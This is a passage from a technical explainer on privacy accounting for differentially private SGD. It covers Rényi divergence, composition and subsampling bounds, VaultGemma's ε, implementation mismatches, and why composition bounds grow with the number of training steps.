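# Privacy accounting for DP-SGD: why composition bounds grow without limit, and when output perturbation over a bounded domain gives a smaller bound

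## DP-SGD and what its privacy guarantee measures

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the standard method for training a machine-learning model on sensitive records while limiting what the model can reveal about any one of them. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in many small steps, each of which lowers the model's error on a batch of training records. DP-SGD also caps how much each record can contribute to a step and adds random noise to the step. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) gave the algorithm the form that most software still follows.

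DP-SGD is meant to address the worry that models memorise their training data. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports on a language model that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start. To test for memorisation, researchers gave models the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of about a million excerpts from the training text and checked whether the models produced the next 50. They detected no exact or near matches from the DP-SGD model, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some.

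A test like that can only find the leaks it was designed to detect. Privacy accounting is the attempt to prove a limit on all leakage from a given training run. The usual accounting adds a privacy loss for every step, so its bound grows for as long as training continues. If the weights are kept inside a bounded region, a second argument gives a bound that does not depend on the number of steps, but it may be too large to be useful. Comparing the two bounds requires a precise definition of the quantity they limit.

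### Adjacent datasets, ε and δ

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same algorithm on two almost identical datasets. Take a dataset X of n records, and replace one record with any other record whatever. The result, X′, is adjacent to X. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[A(X) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(X′) ∈ E] + δ.

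The simplest interpretation of ε, from *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017), is as a limit on how much a person's record can raise the chance of a bad outcome. Suppose a patient fears that a model trained on hospital records will lead an insurer to refuse her. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 with somebody else's record in place of hers, then with ε = 1 her own record can raise it to at most e times that, about 2.7 in 1,000, plus δ. With ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, which puts the bound above 1, so it no longer limits her risk. Values that high do occur. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2022 that needed ε of about 8 to pass 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition benchmark.

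The δ term allows the privacy guarantee to fail, so it must be tiny. An algorithm that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition and expose δn people on average. The usual advice is therefore to choose δ far below 1/n.

Replacing a record is only one convention for adjacency. Others add or remove a record, or swap it for a blank "zero" record. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) estimate in *How to DP-fy ML* that the same ε means roughly twice as strong a guarantee under replacement. The reason is sensitivity, the largest distance that changing one record can move a computed quantity. If the quantity is a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, removing one number moves it by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a +1 moves it by 2. Modi and colleagues use the add-or-remove convention and *VaultGemma* uses the zero-record one, so their ε values are not directly comparable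 with values computed under replacement.

The guarantee also depends on how a record is defined. In *VaultGemma*, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so two sequences that contain the same passage count as two separate records.

### One step of training

Write wₜ for the weights after t steps. At each step DP-SGD takes a batch Bₜ of b records and computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each record i: the direction in which the error on that record rises fastest, with a length that gives the steepness. It then shortens any gradient longer than a fixed norm C,

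ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖),

and updates the weights:

wₜ₊₁ = Π[ wₜ − (η/b) · Σ ḡᵢ + Gₜ ].

The sum runs over the batch, η is the step size, and Gₜ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, drawn again at each step. Π is a projection, explained below. Chien and Li (2024) write the step this way in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*.

The second operation, clipping, limits the length of each record's gradient, which could otherwise be enormous, for example if the record is mislabelled. With C = 2, a gradient of (6, 8), whose length is 10, becomes (1.2, 1.6), while a gradient of length 2 or less stays the same. Engineers often clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, and then they can usually clip the average instead. Privacy requires clipping each record's gradient before averaging, because a single huge gradient could reverse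 the direction of the average, however many records went into it, and clipping the average afterwards would leave that direction reversed.

Once every gradient has length at most C, replacing one record changes the sum by at most 2C: the worst case is a gradient of length C that turns into its exact opposite. Averaging then spreads this change over the batch. If each step uses all n records (a "full batch"), the replaced record moves the weights by at most

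s = 2ηC/n.

We call this the one-step shift. It is the sensitivity of a single full-batch step, measured between two steps that start from the *same* weights. With smaller batches, a record moves the weights by up to 2ηC/b if the batch includes it, and otherwise not at all.

The noise is meant to hide the shift. Papers measure its size at different points in the calculation, but here σ is always the standard deviation of the noise on the weights. Abadi and colleagues add noise to the sum of the clipped gradients, with a standard deviation of C times a "noise multiplier", then divide by the batch size b and multiply by η. Their noise multiplier must therefore be multiplied by ηC/b to get σ. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write the noise as η times a Gaussian, so their σ must be multiplied by η to get the σ used here. They list two other papers'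 conventions in a footnote.

How large the noise in *VaultGemma* appears depends on the convention used to report it. The noise multiplier was 0.614 and the expected batch size was 517,989, so the noise on each coordinate of the averaged gradient was about 1.2 millionths of C. Setting one record to zero can move that average by at most 1.9 millionths of C, which makes the noise comparable to one record's largest possible effect, even though it looks negligible on its own.

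Finally, the algorithm projects the result of the noisy step onto a fixed convex set of diameter D, such as a ball, by moving it to the nearest point in the set. Two runs therefore end at most D apart, no matter how their data differed or how long they ran. Projection also never increases the distance between two points, so the limit s on a single step still holds after projection.

Ordinary implementations leave the projection out. The algorithm of Abadi and colleagues ends with the noisy step, as do the versions that Modi and colleagues and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) give a decade later. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the library that supplied *VaultGemma*'s clipping and noise, lists the key components of private training as batch selection, clipping, noise addition, accounting and, optionally, auditing. Altschuler and Talwar call the bounded set a mild constraint because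 performance guarantees for optimisers on convex losses depend on a similar diameter anyway. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a model trained without projection has no D, so no bound that relies on D applies to it.

### Rényi divergence

The pair (ε, δ) is a good way to state a result and an awkward way to reach one. As Mironov points out, adding Gaussian noise once satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and picking any single pair throws away information about the rest. Most analyses therefore work with a different measure of how far apart two distributions are and convert at the end. For distributions P and Q and an order α > 1, the Rényi divergence is

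R_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[ (P(x)/Q(x))^α ],

where x is drawn from Q and the logarithm is natural. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times likelier the output x is under P than under Q. Raising it to the power α gives extra weight to the outputs that would tell an attacker most. As α grows, the largest ratio comes to dominate, and in the limit the divergence is the logarithm of that ratio, which brings back differential privacy with δ = 0.

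An algorithm A satisfies Rényi differential privacy (RDP) of order α if R_α(A(X)‖A(X′)) is at most some number ε(α) for every adjacent pair X, X′. From here on, "privacy loss" means this ε(α) unless it is stated with a δ.

For DP-SGD the case that matters is a pair of Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart. Start in one dimension, with P centred at 0 and Q at Δ. The expectation is the integral of P(x)^α · Q(x)^(1−α), and the exponent inside it is −1/(2σ²) times

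αx² + (1 − α)(x − Δ)² = (x − (1 − α)Δ)² + α(1 − α)Δ².

The squared term on the right is just another Gaussian curve with its centre moved, and together with the constant in front it integrates to 1. What remains is exp(α(α − 1)Δ²/(2σ²)). Take the logarithm, divide by α − 1, and the result is

R_α(P‖Q) = αΔ²/(2σ²).

The same formula holds when the weights have many coordinates. The noise in each coordinate is independent, and *Rethinking Layer-wise Gaussian Noise Injection* (2025) states that divergences add for independent Gaussian components. The squared differences in the coordinates therefore sum to Δ², where Δ is now the straight-line distance between the two means. The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights. The divergence depends only on the squared ratio of distance to noise, so halving the noise quadruples the divergence.

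Another property does a great deal of work in later arguments. If someone takes the output of A and applies any function h that does not look at the data again, the divergence cannot go up:

R_α(h(P)‖h(Q)) ≤ R_α(P‖Q).

To see why, suppose h merges several outputs into one. The likelihood ratio of the merged output is a weighted average of the old ratios, and the α-th power of an average is never more than the average of the α-th powers. By this result, called the post-processing property, an attacker can't weaken the guarantee by processing the output. Projection doesn't weaken it either, since the set was fixed in advance.

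Getting back to (ε, δ) takes one line. Mironov proved that an algorithm with Rényi loss ε(α) is also differentially private with

ε = ε(α) + log(1/δ)/(α − 1)

for any δ between 0 and 1. The proof starts from an inequality that RDP implies for every set E of outputs: if q is the probability of E under X′, its probability under X is at most (e^ε(α) · q) raised to the power (α − 1)/α. When e^ε(α) · q is no more than δ^(α/(α−1)), that expression is at most δ, and δ alone covers it. When it is larger, rearranging the expression gives at most q times e^ε(α) times δ^(−1/(α−1)), which is the stated ε written as a factor.

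The order α can be chosen freely, so one picks the value that gives the smallest total. Suppose Δ = 1 and σ = 2, so that ε(α) = α/8, and let δ be 10⁻⁵. The formula gives 11.8 at α = 2, 2.5 at α = 10, and 6.5 at α = 50. Most of the total comes from the δ term at low orders and from the divergence at high orders. The bound is still somewhat loose at the best order, and Modi and colleagues list conversion between definitions as one way that accounting overstates privacy loss.

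### What the attacker sees

The definitions refer to the "output" of an algorithm. For a training run, this can mean either the transcript, which is the full sequence of weights w₁, w₂, …, w_T produced by T steps, or only the last iterate, w_T.

In federated learning, a server trains a model with the help of many phones or other devices and repeatedly sends them the partly trained model. Anyone who keeps every version has the sequence of models that led to the final one. For *VaultGemma*, Google trained for 100,000 steps and then published only the finished weights. Researchers call this the hidden-state setting, in which the attacker has the final weights w_T and knows how the training worked but never sees the earlier weights. A developer can create this setting by not publishing checkpoints, as Modi and colleagues note. An attacker who can only query the model and can't see its weights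 learns even less.

The standard analysis of DP-SGD does not use this difference. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that it formally treats the whole sequence of noisy gradients, the transcript, as the output, even though people mostly apply it when they intend to release only the final model. The analysis is still valid in that case because the last iterate, w_T, is a function of the transcript, and by post-processing any bound for the transcript also holds for w_T. But a bound proved for w_T alone does not apply if the intermediate checkpoints are released. *VaultGemma*'s guarantee, ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, comes from standard accounting of this sort, so it would still hold if Google had published all 100,000 intermediate versions. It does not show whether the one version Google did publish leaks less than the bound allows.

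A proven ε is an upper bound. For a given δ, there is a smallest ε for which the defining inequality holds for every adjacent pair of datasets and every set of outputs. Modi and colleagues call this the true privacy parameter. Hardly anyone can compute it for a real training run, but audits, which are attacks staged to measure leakage, can approach it from below. Suppose an accounting method gives an ε of 3 after 1,000 steps and 30 after 10,000. The leakage may have grown tenfold, or the true ε may have been 2 both times, with the proof getting looser as the run got longer. The standard bounds for DP-SGD grow without limit as training continues, and Altschuler and Talwar ask whether this growth is a fact about the algorithm or a failure of the analysis.

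### A small example

Chien and Li plot their bounds for a toy problem small enough to check by hand, with n = 5 records, clipping norm C = 2, step size η = 0.1, a domain of diameter D = 1 and noise of standard deviation σ = 1 on the weights. Every step uses the full batch. For bounds that also depend on the shape of the loss, they set the smoothness constant L to 1, meaning that the gradient changes by no more than the distance the weights move. They use these values so that the curves fit on one chart, but noise in each coordinate as large as the whole domain is too much for training a useful model.

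The one-step shift follows directly. Replacing one of the five records changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most 2 × 2 = 4 and their average by at most 4/5 = 0.8. Multiplying by the step size gives

s = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

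## How the privacy loss of a training run is added up

Suppose two runs of full-batch DP-SGD, one on X and one on the adjacent dataset X′, have reached the same weights. The next step sends each run to a random point in a Gaussian cloud of standard deviation σ, and the centres of the two clouds lie at most s apart. By the formula for a pair of Gaussians, the privacy loss of the step is at most

αs²/(2σ²).

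In the five-record example, where s = 0.08 and σ = 1, this comes to 0.0032α.

After that step, the two runs have different weights, so their gradients differ on every record, and their average gradients at the next step can differ by much more than s. Adding up the privacy loss across steps therefore requires an argument that avoids comparing runs at different weights.

### The composition lemma

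In this argument, the output is the whole transcript. For any observed wₜ, an attacker with the transcript can calculate how likely the observed wₜ₊₁ was if the dataset was X and if it was X′. Both calculations start from the same wₜ, so the one-step bound applies to each step.

Mironov proves the lemma for two stages. Suppose the first has a loss of at most ε₁ at order α, and the second has a loss of at most ε₂ at the same order *whatever the first one produced*. Releasing both results then has a loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. For the proof, write p₁ and q₁ for the densities of w₁ under X and X′, and p₂ and q₂ for the densities of w₂ given w₁. The likelihood ratio of the pair (w₁, w₂) is the product of the two ratios, and the average of its α-th power under X′ is

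∫ q₁ (p₁/q₁)^α [ ∫ q₂ (p₂/q₂)^α dw₂ ] dw₁.

The inner integral is at most e^((α−1)ε₂) for every value of w₁, so we can replace it with this constant and move the constant outside the outer integral. The remaining integral is at most e^((α−1)ε₁). Taking the logarithm of the product of the two bounds and dividing by α − 1 gives ε₁ + ε₂.

Repeating this for T full-batch steps gives a total of

Tαs²/(2σ²),

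which rises with T for as long as training lasts. T steps with noise σ cost the same as one step with noise σ/√T.

The lemma is "adaptive" because each step may depend on everything released before it. A trainer could even change the step size halfway through training, after looking at the weights, provided the bound on each step's privacy loss holds for every possible history. The lemma therefore counts every step at its worst-case privacy loss.

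The order α has to be the same in every term. Accounting software therefore keeps a separate total for each of a long list of orders and picks the best order only at the end. When the total has the form cα, the best choice has a formula. The conversion to (ε, δ) gives cα + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), which is smallest at α = 1 + √(log(1/δ)/c), where it equals

ε = c + 2√(c · log(1/δ)).

After 100 steps of the five-record example, c is 0.32. With δ = 10⁻⁵ the best order is 7 and ε is about 4.2.

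### Why random batches cost less

Most training uses small random batches, and a record can't leak through a step that doesn't use it. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Mironov, Talwar and Zhang, 2019) gives the standard analysis. The mechanism chooses a batch by Poisson sampling, which includes each record independently with probability q. It then computes a function of the batch and adds Gaussian noise to the result. The batch size varies from step to step around an average of b = qn.

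In DP-SGD, the function is the sum of the clipped gradients. The privacy loss depends on z, the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the function's sensitivity. Mironov and colleagues define adjacency as adding or removing one record, so the sensitivity of the sum is the clipping norm C, and z is the usual noise multiplier.

The worst case is one-dimensional. Once the rest of the batch is fixed, the two runs differ only along the direction of the extra record's gradient, which can be rotated onto a single axis. We then only need to compare two distributions on a line. One is a Gaussian centred at 0 with standard deviation z. The other is a mixture that samples from that Gaussian with probability 1 − q and from a copy centred at 1 with probability q.

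Let r be the likelihood ratio of the shifted Gaussian to the unshifted one. The ratio of the mixture to the unshifted Gaussian is 1 + q(r − 1), and the average of its α-th power expands to

1 + αq · E[r − 1] + ½α(α − 1)q² · E[(r − 1)²] + …

A likelihood ratio averages 1 under the distribution in its denominator, so the term in q is zero. The leading term is the one in q², where E[(r − 1)²] = e^(1/z²) − 1, or about 1/z² when z is large. The loss of the step is therefore roughly αq²/(2z²). If the step were certain to use the record, its loss would be α/(2z²), so a 1% chance of selection reduces the loss by a factor of about 10,000.

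The saving depends on the attacker not knowing which records the trainer drew. *Great but Manageable Expectations*, a mathematical blog post from 2019, proves a subsampling theorem that works for any private mechanism, but that theorem gives only one factor of q. Its proof averages the privacy loss over the possible batches, as if the attacker could see each batch. The attacker would then see the full loss with probability q and none otherwise. Hiding the batch mixes these two cases together, which gives the second factor of q.

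The approximation αq²/(2z²) is not itself a bound, because it drops the higher terms. The bound that Mironov and colleagues prove is four times as large,

ε(α) ≤ 2αq²/z²,

and it needs q ≤ 1/5 and z ≥ 4. The order must also satisfy two conditions. With L = log(1 + 1/(q(α − 1))), they are

α ≤ ½z²L − 2 log z,

α ≤ (½z²L² − log 5 − 2 log z) / (L + log(qα) + 1/(2z²)).

For q = 0.01 and z = 4 these allow orders up to about 14.

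The reason for the limits is easiest to see in the exact formula. When α is a whole number, the average of the α-th power is a finite sum over k from 0 to α:

Σ (α choose k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · e^(k(k−1)/(2z²)).

The factor q^k shrinks as k grows, but the exponential factor eventually outweighs it because its exponent grows with k². Once α gets close to 2z² log(1/q), the last term dominates the sum and the privacy loss per step rises sharply. That term represents very rare outputs that make it almost certain the record was in the batch. The closed formula holds only for orders low enough to keep this term small. Software can evaluate the sum itself, which has no such restriction, and Mironov and colleagues extend it to fractional orders with a convergent series.

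None of this directly covers replacement adjacency. Mironov and colleagues list a 2018 result by Bun and others for replacement with fixed-size batches. That result has a factor of 6 where the bound by Mironov and colleagues has 2, and it holds under different conditions. Under replacement, the sensitivity in z is 2C rather than C.

### What each accountant tightened

The use of random batches to reduce privacy loss in noisy gradient descent predates differentially private deep learning. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied an algorithm that uses one randomly chosen record per step and runs for n² steps, where n is the number of records. Sampling divides the ε of each step by about n. Under the strong composition theorem, which they also used, the ε of many small steps grows roughly with the square root of their number, so the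 total ε for n² steps is about n times that of one step. This cancels the reduction from sampling, apart from logarithmic factors.

Strong composition describes each step by a single pair (ε, δ). In Mironov's form, k steps have a combined ε of √(2k log(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1) and a combined δ of kδ + δ′. The Gaussian mechanism satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, so using one pair discards most of the available information. The *moments accountant* of Abadi and colleagues retains more of it. It uses the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at an output, and records the logarithm of the average of e^(λ · loss) for many values of λ. It adds these logarithms across steps for each λ and converts the totals to (ε, δ) once, at the end. For the same ε, the noise required is smaller than under strong composition by a factor of about √log(k/δ), where δ is the target for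 the whole run.

With λ = α − 1, each recorded moment is α − 1 times the Rényi divergence of order α. Mironov's 2017 paper defined privacy in terms of this divergence and gave the composition lemma as a general property of it, so that different kinds of noisy computation could share one budget. In 2019, *Great but Manageable Expectations* tried to reconstruct the 2016 argument but could not prove that the one-dimensional comparison is the worst case. Later that year, Mironov and colleagues proved this for Poisson sampling with add-or-remove adjacency and supplied the precise calculation for sampled batches. *Great but Manageable Expectations* also pointed out that the main 2016 theorem of Abadi and colleagues leaves out a condition its proof uses, that q is at most of order 1/z. Software that evaluates the sum does not rely on that theorem.

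An example from Abadi and colleagues, with q = 0.01, z = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, shows how much these refinements lower the privacy bound. The table lists their two published values and three calculated from the formulas above.

| Method of accounting | ε |
|---|---|
| Full cost at every step, no credit for sampling | 432 |
| General subsampling theorem (factor q) | about 16 |
| Strong composition (Abadi and colleagues) | 9.34 |
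| Closed formula 2αq²/z² | 2.5 |
| Moments accountant (Abadi and colleagues) | 1.26 |

The last value, 1.26, is the sum of two terms at α = 20. The exact sum gives a total loss of 0.65 over the 10,000 steps, and the δ term adds 11.5/19, or 0.61. All five numbers are valid upper bounds for the same run with the same noise. A developer who relied on strong composition would have to add far more noise than necessary to reach an ε of 1.26.

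Later methods try to avoid the loss from the final conversion. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes privacy by the lowest false negative rate an attacker can achieve at each false positive rate when guessing which of two datasets the trainer used. The paper proves that this gives an asymptotically sharper (ε, δ) guarantee than the moments accountant, but a particular run may be far from the limit that the result describes.

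Numerical accountants keep the entire distribution of the privacy loss. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, describe this as the common way to analyse DP-SGD. The method starts from a worst-case pair of distributions for one step, such as the Gaussian and the mixture above. The losses of separate steps add, so software can compute the distribution of their sum and, from that, the δ for any ε. The software has to divide the continuous distribution into pieces, but it can round each piece so that errors only overstate the leakage. When Ganesh and colleagues used the method to bound how well an attacker could reconstruct a secret, the overstatement was sometimes too large for the bound to be usable.

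### VaultGemma's 100,000 steps

Google used a numerical accountant of this kind to compute *VaultGemma*'s ε of 2.0 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The run had 100,000 steps, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of z = 0.614. The paper doesn't give the number of sequences n, but if the 13 trillion training tokens were split into sequences of 1,024, n was about 12.7 billion. That would make q about 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ and mean the run used each sequence about four times on average.

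The closed formula does not apply here because z is far below 4. It would give an ε of about 0.29, which is far too low. The exact sum gives the following totals over 100,000 steps.

| Order α | Privacy loss ε(α) | δ term | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.004 | 7.64 | 7.65 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 4.59 | 4.59 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 3.82 | 3.83 |
| 8 | 18.2 | 3.28 | 21.5 |

The last term of the sum starts to dominate between orders 7 and 8, as expected from 2z² log(1/q), which is 7.6 here. Using fractional orders between 7 and 8 lowers ε to about 3.7, the smallest value that Rényi accounting with Mironov's conversion can give. The privacy loss at order 7 is almost zero, and nearly all of the 3.7 is the δ term. A higher order would shrink that term, but the privacy loss jumps too sharply for ε to fall any further.

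A direct calculation of δ shows why the numerical accountant does better. The ordinary steps of this run contribute little, since their combined privacy loss has a standard deviation of only about 0.05. To reach a loss of 2, a single step has to produce an output about five clipping norms out in the direction of the record's gradient. That takes noise of 6.5 standard deviations if the batch contains the record and 8.2 if it doesn't. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of steps, and subtracting the part that e^ε already covers, gives a δ of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ at ε = 2. This is well below the published 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At the published δ, the same estimate gives an ε of about 1.7. The estimate would match the published ε of 2.0 if the dataset had around 9.5 billion sequences instead of 12.7 billion.

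So the reported value is plausible, and the gap between it and 3.7 comes from the conversion. The Rényi divergences in the table are exact for the worst-case pair, but Mironov's formula does not use the full shape of the privacy loss distribution, because it bounds the chance of a large loss from one moment at a time.

### Shuffled batches

An accountant computes a guarantee for the algorithm its formulas describe, which isn't always the one the code runs. Abadi and colleagues already acknowledged one mismatch, saying that they assume independent sampling "for ease of analysis" but that in practice implementations shuffle the records and split them into batches for efficiency. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Chua and others that found implementations that still shuffle but report guarantees for Poisson sampling.

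The difference between shuffling and Poisson sampling matters because shuffling uses each record exactly once per pass through the data. Under Poisson sampling, the next batch contains a given record with probability q, regardless of what happened in earlier batches. With shuffling, an attacker who has good evidence that the record was in none of the earlier batches can infer that it is in the last one. The composition lemma requires a bound on each step's privacy loss that holds for every history, and the bound computed with q = 0.01 does not hold for that last batch.

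A safe alternative is to ignore the randomness in how batches are chosen. If adjacency means blanking a record, the two runs can use the same shuffle, and the record affects one step per pass, adding the full privacy loss of α/(2z²) each time. In the example of Abadi and colleagues, 10,000 steps make 100 passes, so this method gives an ε of about 15, compared with 1.26 from the Poisson calculation. The true value for shuffled batches may be much lower than 15, but the Poisson calculation doesn't prove that.

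VaultGemma's developers instead changed their data pipeline to draw Poisson batches during training. The pipeline pads small batches and truncates large ones to a fixed size, which suits the hardware. Padding made up less than 2% of the batch, and the developers saw no significant slowdown. Their accounting uses a method that Chua and others designed for truncated batches.

### Dividing by the batch size

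Wang and colleagues themselves study a mismatch in how gradients are averaged. The sampled Gaussian mechanism releases a noisy *sum* of gradients. Training code divides this sum by a batch size, and the usual analysis treats the division as post-processing that doesn't increase the privacy loss. That is correct only if the runs on the two adjacent datasets divide by the same number. Under add-or-remove adjacency, one dataset has n records and the other has n + 1, so with a fixed sampling rate q the expected batch sizes are qn and q(n + 1). Dividing by these leaves slightly different amounts of noise in the two runs.

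The difference in any one coordinate is tiny, but it appears in every coordinate, and an attacker can combine them. For two Gaussians whose standard deviations differ by a factor of 1 + 1/n, the Rényi divergence of order α is about α/n², so a model with d weights adds roughly αd/n² to the privacy loss of each step. Sampling doesn't reduce this, because the divisor differs even on steps that leave the extra record out. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens as the number of weights grows, and that with full batches the excess over the claimed guarantee is actual leakage, not the result of a loose bound.

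Wang and colleagues also audited the training code of four published methods, three of which use Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD. All four leaked more than the standard analysis allows, but the tests heavily favoured the attacker. Each covered a single training step on a dataset of four or five records, with a model of more than 20,000 weights, and in the largest cases more than a million. For realistic data, the evidence is theoretical. They calculate that at 60,000 records, the size of the MNIST set of handwritten digits, the guarantees of the three methods that divide by the expected batch size are still noticeably weaker than claimed. The calculated limit for the fourth method, which divides by the actual size of each batch, stays close to the claim.

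The effect can also be large under the rough formula. With 1.5 million weights and 60,000 records, αd/n² is about 0.0004α per step, more than a hundred times the privacy loss per step in the example of Abadi and colleagues. However, the noise level leaks only the number of records. That number helps an attacker who knows every record but one and doesn't know whether the last is in the dataset, which is the attacker that add-or-remove adjacency assumes. The problem disappears if adjacency means replacing a record, because both datasets then have n records and the same expected batch size. It also disappears under add-or-remove adjacency if the trainer divides by a constant chosen in advance.

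Recent versions of Opacus come close to this by accident. Wang and colleagues reviewed its releases and found that version 0.13.0 divides by the actual batch size, versions 0.14 to 1.4 by the expected size, and version 1.5 by the expected size rounded down to a whole number. Rounding gives most pairs of adjacent datasets the same divisor, and the standard guarantee holds for those pairs. It fails for pairs where the extra record raises the rounded size to the next whole number. An earlier audit by Cebere and others, which they cite, measured an ε of about 2.5 on a small dataset where Opacus reported 1.2, and found no such gap on large datasets.

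## Why the total has no upper limit

The composition total for T full-batch steps, Tαs²/(2σ²), grows linearly with T, so a long enough run exceeds any limit the developer has set. According to *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023), trainers who rely on this bound have to restrict the number of steps and accept a less well-optimised model. Restricting the steps improves privacy only if the actual leakage also grows with the number of steps.

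### How ε grows with the number of steps

Write ρ for Ts²/(2σ²), so that the run has a privacy loss of ρα at every order α. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, turned guarantees of this form into a definition of privacy with ρ as its only parameter. In this notation, the conversion to (ε, δ) at the best order is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · log(1/δ)).

While ρ is small, the square-root term dominates and ε grows like √T, so quadrupling the number of steps doubles ε. Once ρ passes 4 log(1/δ), the first term is larger and ε grows almost in proportion to T. In the five-record example, with δ = 10⁻⁵, ρ passes this threshold after about 14,400 steps.

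The two kinds of growth come from the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihood ratio at a random output. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that for two Gaussians this log ratio is itself Gaussian, with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. In the example, the mean is 0.32 and the standard deviation 0.8 after 100 steps, and they rise to 32 and 8 after 10,000. An (ε, δ) guarantee allows the log ratio to exceed ε with a probability of only about δ, so ε has to be about four standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation grows like √T and accounts for nearly all of ε in a short run, but the mean grows like T and accounts for most of ε in a long one.

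### What a tighter accountant changes

Better accounting can remove the part of ε that comes from the conversion. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives the exact relation between ε and δ for two Gaussians whose centres are μ standard deviations apart:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. For T full-batch steps, μ is s√T/σ. The table compares the two calculations for the five-record example at δ = 10⁻⁵.

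| Steps T | ρ | ε from the conversion | Exact ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0032 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 70 | 65 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,200 | 3,584 | 3,540 |

The exact calculation removes almost a third of ε for a single step but only about 1% after a million steps.

Researchers are still tightening the bounds for random batches. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, shows that for fixed-size batches under replacement adjacency, a Rényi accountant can give a smaller ε on long runs than accountants that keep the whole distribution of the privacy loss, which Bok calls lossless. Lossless accountants are usually thought to always do at least as well. The Rényi accountant can do better here because it needs a worst case of one step for only one order at a time, while a lossless accountant needs a single pair of distributions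 that is at least as bad as every real pair at every threshold of the likelihood ratio. For this kind of sampling, the lossless accountant has to splice two different pairs together, and the result overstates the leakage more as the steps add up.

Both kinds of accountant still combine T copies of a one-step worst case, and Bok's own bound contains the one-step Rényi loss multiplied by T. A better one-step bound therefore slows the growth but doesn't stop it. For a small sampling rate q and a large noise multiplier z, the two earlier Rényi bounds that Bok compares are roughly 8αq²/z² and 2αq²/z² per step, so the second allows four times as many steps for the same total. Bok also shows that, with the noise multiplier fixed, the guarantee has no finite limit as T goes to infinity if q stays the same, but tends to one if q shrinks so that Tq² approaches a constant. A run 100 times as long would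 then need batches a tenth of the size.

### When the attacker has the transcript

If a developer publishes every version of the weights, the worst-case privacy loss grows along with the bound. An attacker who knows both candidate datasets can use each published wₜ to calculate the centre of the next noisy step under X and under X′. In the worst case, the two centres are s apart at every step. The attacker subtracts the centre for X from the observed wₜ₊₁ and measures the remainder's component in the direction of the centre for X′. This measurement averages 0 if the model was trained on X and s if it was trained on X′.

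One measurement is almost worthless, since in the example the shift is 0.08 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging T of them shrinks the noise to σ/√T and leaves the shift as it was, so the attacker sees a signal of

s√T/σ

standard deviations. After 100 steps this is 0.8, enough to guess the dataset correctly about 66% of the time if both are equally likely. After 10,000 steps it is 8, and the guess is wrong about 3 times in 100,000. For comparison, *Gaussian Differential Privacy* describes a signal of 1 as borderline private and a signal of 3 as basically non-private.

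An attacker who sees the whole transcript can do no better than add up the measurements. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) gives the argument. The T measurements together form a point in T-dimensional space. Under one dataset that point comes from a round Gaussian cloud centred at (0, …, 0), and under the other from an identical cloud centred at (s, …, s). Only the position along the line through the two centres helps to tell the clouds apart, and the sum of the measurements gives that position. An attacker can therefore achieve the exact ε in the table, so no future accountant can prove a smaller bound for the transcript.

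The guarantee covers every possible record, including a mislabelled one that the model never fits. The bound therefore has to allow for the worst case, a record whose gradient stays at the clipping norm throughout training. A record that the model soon fits has a shrinking gradient and leaks less.

A bounded domain does not necessarily stop the attack. The attacker measures each step from the published wₜ, so the limit on how far apart the two runs can drift doesn't matter. Projection does remove some information, because a step that overshoots the boundary is published only as the nearest point in the domain. In a model with a single weight confined to an interval of length 1, with σ = 1 as in the example, well over half of the steps overshoot, and the attacker then learns only which end the weight hit. Even so, for a shift as small as 0.08, at least 79% of the Fisher information about the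 shift remains after each projection, wherever in the interval the step began. After 10,000 steps, the signal is still a little over 7 standard deviations, compared with 8 without projection.

### When the attacker has only the final weights

Hiding the earlier weights looks as if it should help, but without a bounded domain there are losses for which it makes no difference at all. Let the loss on every record be linear in the weights. Each record then has the same gradient at every step, wherever the weights are, and the full-batch updates add up to

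w_T = w₀ − Tη · (average clipped gradient) + (sum of T noise terms).

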